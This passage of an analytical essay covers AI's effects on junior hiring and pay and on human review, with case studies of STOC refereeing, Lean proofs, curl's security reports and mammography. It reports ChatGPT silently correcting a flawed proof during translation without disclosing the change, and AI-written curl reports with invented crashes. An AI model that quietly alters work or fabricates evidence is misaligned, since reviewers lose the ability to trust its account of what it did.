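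Brynjolfsson and colleagues also scored occupations on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice rather than from textbooks. Mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations with higher scores, even after accounting for education. The score includes skills such as coaching and resolving conflicts, which seem close to judgment, but also mechanical knowledge.

### Is AI the cause?

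The researchers don't claim to have measured AI's effect. In the version of their data that goes back to 2018, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the group most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed group. When they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the drop halves to 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

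The trend also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones early in the pandemic, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of the decline only reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 left young workers in exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic relative position.

Higher interest rates are a weaker explanation. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same team argued that rates don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. Accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the August paper's 18-point estimate. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of rates on office work.

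The size of the decline in the whole economy is less certain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, adds that the two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The decline in junior hiring at the firms in ADP's data is well documented, but the 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for every employer.

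*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* covers white-collar employment as a whole. The Burning Glass Institute produced this November 2026 report with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US Commerce Secretary, helped to found. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to firms hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

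In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy it hardly changed. That difference points towards AI as a cause, but excessive hiring in those industries during the pandemic and higher interest rates are other possible causes, according to the report.

The 1.5 million shortfall is also sensitive to the trend line, and would shrink by more than a fifth if the line were 1% lower. Since the count covers all white-collar jobs, it can't show whether firms want more or less judgment. A firm could hire fewer people to write reports while offering more pay to hire someone to check them.

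Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services led job openings in October 2026. The overall openings rate reached 4.6%, its highest since May 2024, but the hiring rate held steady. This might mean that employers can't find people with the right judgment. It might also mean very little, because AI can lead employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note.

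### Has pay risen?

A fall in junior hiring can make pay appear to rise. Suppose a department has four juniors earning $60,000 and six seniors earning $120,000, for an average of $96,000. If the juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises by 25%, although nobody has had a raise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Inflation-adjusted base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs for those who stayed, but starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed jobs for older new hires. Starting pay is probably the better guide to scarcity, because firms have to match the market to attract someone new. The faster rise for older hires is the closest the data come to showing a premium for experience, but it is small compared with the gap in young people's employment. Overall, base pay followed similar trends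 whatever a worker's age or exposure.

Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are largest in many of the exposed, high-income occupations. If a bank competes for senior staff with bigger bonuses, these figures won't show it. Software developers are a partial exception to the flat pattern. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones, the opposite of what scarce experience would predict, though the difference later narrowed. Firms may simply have stopped hiring lower-paid young developers, which would raise the average pay of the youngest group.

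Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, find a larger effect on pay. They work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm with a financial stake in how AI affects business. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on where people actually use Claude. In occupations with high use, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect for top earners.

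AI may have protected high earners' pay without clearly raising it. High earners may be the people whose judgment matters most, although high pay is only a rough sign of judgment. So far, the hiring data support the bottleneck hypothesis better than the pay data do. Firms have kept their experienced workers in exposed occupations, but there is little sign that they are paying them more.

Reviewers are also hard to find in data like these, because a developer who writes code and one who spends all day checking an agent's code can have the same job title. AI companies hire lawyers, doctors and programmers to grade models' answers, and the rates these graders are paid come closer to a price for judgment. But a high rate proves little by itself, since a lawyer who can earn $200 an hour from clients won't grade contracts for $50. It is more useful to compare the grading rate with what the same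 person could earn elsewhere, and to track how the difference changes over time. Average rates could also rise because better models need more specialised graders, even if no individual grader earns more.

Overseeing AI agents may pay well at first because it is new. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes research by David Autor and colleagues on new kinds of work in the US, which pay a premium because few people have the expertise. If that applies to overseers, their premium could shrink as more people learn the job. The research covers new work in general, so it gives a reason to expect a premium for oversight but doesn't show that one exists.

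### Which tasks AI removes

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation on pay depends on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise than before. For example, a lawyer might format contracts, look up standard clauses and decide which risks a client should accept. If AI takes over the formatting and lookups, only people who can judge the risks are qualified for the remaining work, so pay rises but employment may fall. If AI judges the risks and leaves the lawyer with the paperwork, many more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment may rise.

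Data on US occupations over about four decades fit this account. According to a summary from MIT, automation raised wages and reduced employment where it removed simple tasks, and did the opposite where it removed expert ones. For example, automation took over the most expert tasks of inventory clerks, according to MIT Sloan. Their employment more than doubled, and their real wages fell by 13%.

The share of a job that AI can do is a poor guide to pay. In lecture slides from MIT (2026), two occupations each lose a quarter of their tasks. Productivity rises in both, but pay rises only in the one that loses its simple tasks. An exposure index would give both the same score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that gains and losses of this kind may cancel out in their pay data, or that employers are slow to change wages.

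Reviewers' pay can rise even as total spending on human judgment falls. Suppose a firm has ten reviewers earning $100,000 each. AI takes over the simple checks, so the firm lays off four reviewers and keeps the six who can handle the hard cases, paying them $130,000 each. Each remaining reviewer earns 30% more, but the firm's spending on reviewers falls by 22%, from $1 million to $780,000.

The opposite could happen to a reviewer whose AI tool finds the problems and suggests fixes. If the reviewer only has to confirm the suggestions, the firm can hire someone with less expertise and pay them less. Both jobs might be called reviewer, so an average for the occupation would hide the difference.

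### How automation can reduce the supply of managers

Experienced people may also become scarce because too few juniors get the chance to learn. The earlier section on firms' choices explains why a firm may not pay for that training. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models the effects on the whole economy.

In the model, everyone starts as a worker with the minimum level of skill. Workers gain skill faster when more tasks are left for people to do, and they choose to become managers once they have enough skill. Managers use their skill, together with AI, to create new tasks, such as new products. But firms also use AI to do existing tasks when it is cheaper than a worker. Cheaper AI therefore adds some tasks that workers can learn from and removes others.

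The net effect can go either way, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| | Before cheaper AI | If AI mostly helps managers | If AI mostly replaces workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the occupation | 100 | 150 | 110 |
| Tasks that AI does | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Tasks people can learn from | 80 | 100 | 40 |

In the last column, workers learn half as fast as before. Over time this reduces managerial skill, which means fewer new tasks and even less for the next group of workers to learn from. In the middle column, the same feedback increases both managerial skill and the number of new tasks.

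Afrouzi and colleagues find that when people can learn a lot on the job, the economy can often settle into either of two lasting states at the same price of AI. In one, entry-level wages are low, so firms leave many tasks to people, who learn from them and become skilled managers. In the other, entry-level wages are higher, firms automate more, and people learn little. Cheaper AI improves the first state but pushes learning in the second towards zero. If AI is cheap enough, an economy in the second state is in what they call a "human-capital trap", where AI does all the entry-level work and nobody learns on the job.

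Firms have little reason to avoid the trap, because their profits are about the same in both states. Workers bear nearly all the loss. A junior worker can't fix the problem by accepting lower pay, because one person's wage is too small to change how much a firm automates.

A tax on all AI use would discourage automation, but it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues instead recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones at the same rate.

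The model's central assumption has some experimental support. Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Afrouzi and colleagues, found that people randomly assigned to use AI built up less skill. But in the model, people learn only by doing real tasks, which leaves out AI tutors and simulated practice. Autor treats it as an open question whether people can gain judgment without the routine work that used to come first. The model's managers create new tasks rather than check AI output, so the result applies to overseers only if both jobs need the same early experience.

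The model describes states that could last, but it doesn't predict which one the US is heading for. The decline in junior hiring is a warning sign. Starting pay for young workers is less informative. In the model, extensive automation goes with higher entry-level wages, but so far starting pay shows no clear relationship with AI exposure. A shortage might also be temporary. In a related model by Friebel and colleagues (2026), firms alternate between a "pyramid" structure with many juniors and a "diamond" structure with relatively few.

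If fewer people learn the work, pay for experienced workers will probably rise eventually, even if AI doesn't make their judgment any more valuable. People who would have started work in 2025 might not have become senior until the 2030s, so the shortage can't show up in pay yet. A rise in reviewers' pay ten years from now might be a sign that firms stopped training new ones.

### Are firms training more reviewers?

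In a survey reported in *9 in 10 HR leaders believe AI will create new entry-level roles* (Hale, 2026), 94% of human-resources leaders expected AI to create such roles within five years, mostly for managing and supervising AI. These leaders may want to sound optimistic in their forecasts, and the ADP data show that firms have so far hired fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI.

*AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* (Grainger, 2026) reports that some juniors are already reviewing AI work. AI agents now write the first reports and basic code that used to fill a graduate's first year, so new employees start checking output earlier. In the same piece, the consultant Josh Bersin warns that juniors can use AI to produce a sophisticated analysis without the experience to evaluate it. Giving them review work early therefore does not by itself train them to do it well.

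Firms might be training existing staff instead, which payroll data wouldn't show. Few developers in the Microsoft survey had seen such training, so it doesn't seem to be common, at least in software. To find out whether firms are training future overseers, researchers could track how many juniors get supervised practice at review, and how many errors those juniors catch a year or two later.

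## Case reports: conference refereeing, open-source projects and radiology

Payroll data can't identify the people who check AI's work, but some of them have described what they did when that work began to pile up. Their accounts can show that a response happens and how it works, but not how common it is, because people who write about an overload are probably more overloaded than most. Conference referees and many open-source maintainers are volunteers, so they usually have no wage that could rise when their attention becomes scarce.

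### Refereeing at a theory conference

A committee of 99 researchers chooses the papers for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problems. The bottleneck is the committee's reading and discussion.

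STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about 17 for each committee member. Submissions also rose 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

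The committee calls its new rules experiments:

| Rule for 2027 | Committee's main reason |
|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Keeps the volume low enough for proper discussion |
| Authors give their names | Authors should stand behind their work |
| Submissions are public | Authors submit complete papers, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
| An author explains the paper in a 20–30 minute video | Shows that the author understands the result |
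| Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it | AI can help check correctness and earlier work |

The first four rules mostly ration the committee's attention. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than five papers, so it does nothing about a newcomer who generates one paper with a few prompts. The video requirement works like a submission fee for everyone, except that it takes time instead of money, and it takes longer for an author who must first learn what the paper says.

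Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. Two STOC rules move work from reviewers to authors. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the videos and may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The call for papers lets the committee reject a paper for poor exposition, so that reviewers don't have to work out its main ideas themselves.

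Some of the burden falls on the wrong people. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the long-running theory blog Computational Complexity, points out that the cap may hurt students whose adviser writes many papers, and that judging videos may hurt authors who aren't native English speakers.

It is too early to say whether the rules reduced submissions. The total exceeded the committee's range, but it might have been even higher without the rules. OpenAI also released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October, less than four weeks before the deadline, which may have encouraged people to try the same thing.

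The fifth rule invests in reviewers by giving them better tools. The committee expects them to use AI "to support, not replace, their judgment", but it can't easily tell whether they do. ICLR also allowed only limited AI help with reviews. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica reports that about half the reviews of her submissions scored above 50% on a tool that detects AI-written text. This is one author's experience, and such tools make mistakes, but if the reviews were mostly AI-written, reviewers had replaced the human check with AI without the conference deciding to.

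AI can also check papers before they reach a referee. STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* describes how the 2026 conference offered authors optional feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini model. This can catch mistakes early, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers.

University departments face the same problem when they hire. A candidate's list of papers used to be a rough measure of ability, but AI has made the list easier to lengthen. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) endorses a proposal by a group of theory faculty that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Departments would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example by asking them to explain the ideas at a blackboard.

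This combines rationing with investment, since the department reads fewer papers and spends more time on each. It could also lead candidates to write fewer papers, because a fourth recent paper would no longer help them get a job. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could test candidates' understanding, but suspects that departments would feel queasy about it.

### When a computer can check the proof

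Much of a theory referee's work is checking that proofs are correct, and computers can now do this easily. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a program can verify every step.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that computing a Fourier transform takes about n times the square root of log n operations in the standard theoretical model, compared with about n log n for the usual method. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) recounts how a blogger rebuilt the Lean proof within a day on one Apple computer. The build took about four hours and found no gaps or added assumptions. When the blogger substituted a different formula in the theorem, the check correctly rejected it. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a larger check, of OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof, using two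 separate programs that went through 95,910 declarations.

An easy check like this replaces human review without the main danger of an AI checker. The program that verifies the steps isn't a language model, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proof.

Suppose a referee spends ten hours on a paper, seven of them checking the proof. If every paper came with a Lean proof, refereeing would take three hours, and 1,665 papers would take less time in total than 800 used to. Submissions would have to more than triple for referees to be as busy as before. Many papers still have no such proof. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, notes that only some of OpenAI's October results came with one, and quotes OpenAI's warning that the others "could have issues."

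The remaining three hours would go to questions that Lean can't settle, such as whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that Lean may verify a different theorem if someone mistranslates the statement. Checking the translation is usually much less work than checking a proof. In the Fourier case, the formal statement is short and readable, and Maier found that it matches the paper.

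A written proof can be wrong even when its Lean translation is valid. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a proof that factorised the polynomial incorrectly, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors instead, without saying so, and returned a valid Lean proof.

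Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean version requires five. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't rely on the Lean check for it.

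AI can help with this work too. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about that estimate, it identified the mismatch in under four minutes. But they had told it which lemma to check, so people still had to suspect a problem first.

The largest remaining task is understanding the results. Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* on 7 October that hardly anyone understood any of the 372 results OpenAI had released the day before. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Although the proof was available in Lean, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson reports that by early November she had studied it with several other leading experts and GPT-6 Astra, probably understood it as well as anyone,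 and was giving two-hour talks on it.

A few hours of computing therefore established that the theorem was true, but some of the world's best specialists worked for about a month before one of them could explain why. AI may shorten that month too. Gasarch mentions that Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the paper and got one. Someone still has to decide which of the 372 results deserve a month of specialists' work.

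Gasarch cites press estimates that OpenAI spent around $15 million on the mathematics, and reports that it then announced $5 million to help mathematicians examine, understand and build on AI-produced results. OpenAI is thus helping to fund the human work that it made scarce. The funding is voluntary, and one gift doesn't show that other AI companies would do the same.

### Security reports at curl

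The open-source program curl transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations. AI has made it easy to search curl's code for security flaws and write reports about them. The bottleneck is deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed records of how the project handled the reports.

Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that a team of seven received three or four reports a week in September 2025. Assessing each one took from hours to days and usually involved several people.

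The first wave of AI reports was mostly false. By January 2026, the share that were real vulnerabilities had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Stenberg's (2026) talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe a report with an invented faulty function, crash and debugging session. The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February.

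The reports then improved, which made the team's work harder. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that false reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The project received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with the help of AI. The team can simply reject a made-up report, but it has to understand a genuine one and then fix and document the flaw. As in Kremer's model, better work at the earlier step made the reviewer's time more valuable, and here it also made each review longer.

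Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* records that about ten new reports arrived each day during one stretch in October. If each took only four hours of work in total, they would occupy five people full-time.

Releasing work unchecked is hardly an option here, and neither is ignoring it. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in the public catalogue of security flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. The project has tried most other things:

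| 2026 | What curl did | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| February | Stopped paying for reports | Rationing |
| July | Refused all reports for a month, except for customers with paid support | Rationing, partly by price |
| October | Limited each contributor to two open pull requests | Rationing |
| October | Moved less serious reports into public view so that more people could help | Investment |
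| By December | Used AI review tools, while people still approved every change | Investment |

The July closure came closest to putting a price on the team's attention. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, told readers that the team would not read about an emergency until August unless the person reporting it had a support contract. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks to deal with the backlog.

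Rationing and openness both shift some risk to curl's users. Attackers could keep working in July, and public reports give them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the project fixes it. Stenberg acknowledges both risks. The team kept the most serious reports private, but over 90% of submissions in recent years were less serious.

One batch of reports gives an idea of what the human step adds. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

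| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The AI was good at finding faults, since 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix. It was much worse at judging which faults were dangerous. The patch in the "completely wrong" report would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about, so accepting every patch unread would have made curl less safe in that respect. The 11% confirmation rate slightly understates the AI's judgment, because the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

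Eleven of the ordinary bugs were still unfixed thirteen days after the batch arrived. When Anthropic sent another 25 reports in early December, the team postponed all of them until after its next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

AI has also brought curl more help. By late November the project had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any previous year, and five newcomers had contributed at least ten changes each. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, credits AI tools and the public list of reports, which gives newcomers something to work on. This is some evidence against the worry that AI leaves newcomers no way to learn. However, Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their work, and suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents wrote. Newcomers use up scarce reviewing time at first,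 and will add to it only if enough of them become reviewers themselves.

Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Donald Knuth also temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books in November, because readers with language models could produce them faster than he could check them. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, a widely used security library, will leave in April 2027, but this isn't a comparable case because the announcement quoted in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* doesn't give AI as a reason.

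### Radiology

Radiology is the best-known test of whether AI makes experts more valuable, partly because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Software can now read many kinds of scan cheaply, but the radiologist's own reading and responsibility for the diagnosis are scarce.

Demand for radiologists has risen since Hinton's remark. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase in income was around a tenth.

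These figures fit the idea that AI complements radiologists, but they would probably look similar if AI had done nothing. An ageing population needs more scans. New radiologists need years of training and a licence, so supply responds slowly. Hospitals also want a doctor who can take responsibility for a missed tumour, which would keep radiologists employed even if software read scans just as well. A better test would compare hospitals that adopted AI at different times, or compare radiologists with specialists who face similar licensing rules and ageing patients but use less AI.

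Radiologists also do more than read scans. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included talking to other doctors and supervising scans. A hospital that automated all the reading would still need people for much of this other work, so a radiologist is further from the "last task" problem than an overseer who only approves AI output.

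Breast screening gives clearer evidence about AI itself. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a 2023 study of 55,581 women, Karin Dembrower and colleagues compared several combinations of readers on the same scans:

| Who read the scans | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

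In the table, the AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, or one more for every 3,700 scans the radiologist read. A second radiologist found eight more, or one for every 6,900 scans. The study counted only cancers that screening found, so it leaves out any that every reader missed. Radiologists discussed the suspicious scans before deciding which women to call back, so even the "AI alone" result depended on human judgment.

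Replacing the second radiologist therefore looks reasonable where radiologists are scarce, because they might find more disease by spending those hours elsewhere. Another Swedish trial, MASAI, instead used AI to set how many radiologists read each scan. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening or to a system in which AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the riskiest, with AI marking suspicious areas. With the AI system, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than with standard screening.

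Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always better. A follow-up published in 2026 eases the opposite concern, that fewer readings would miss dangerous cancers. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at about 1.6 per thousand women compared with 1.8.

These trials support using less radiologist time per mammogram, but we can't predict from them how many radiologists hospitals will employ. A clinic with a backlog can use the saved hours to read other scans, while one without a backlog could save money by hiring fewer radiologists.
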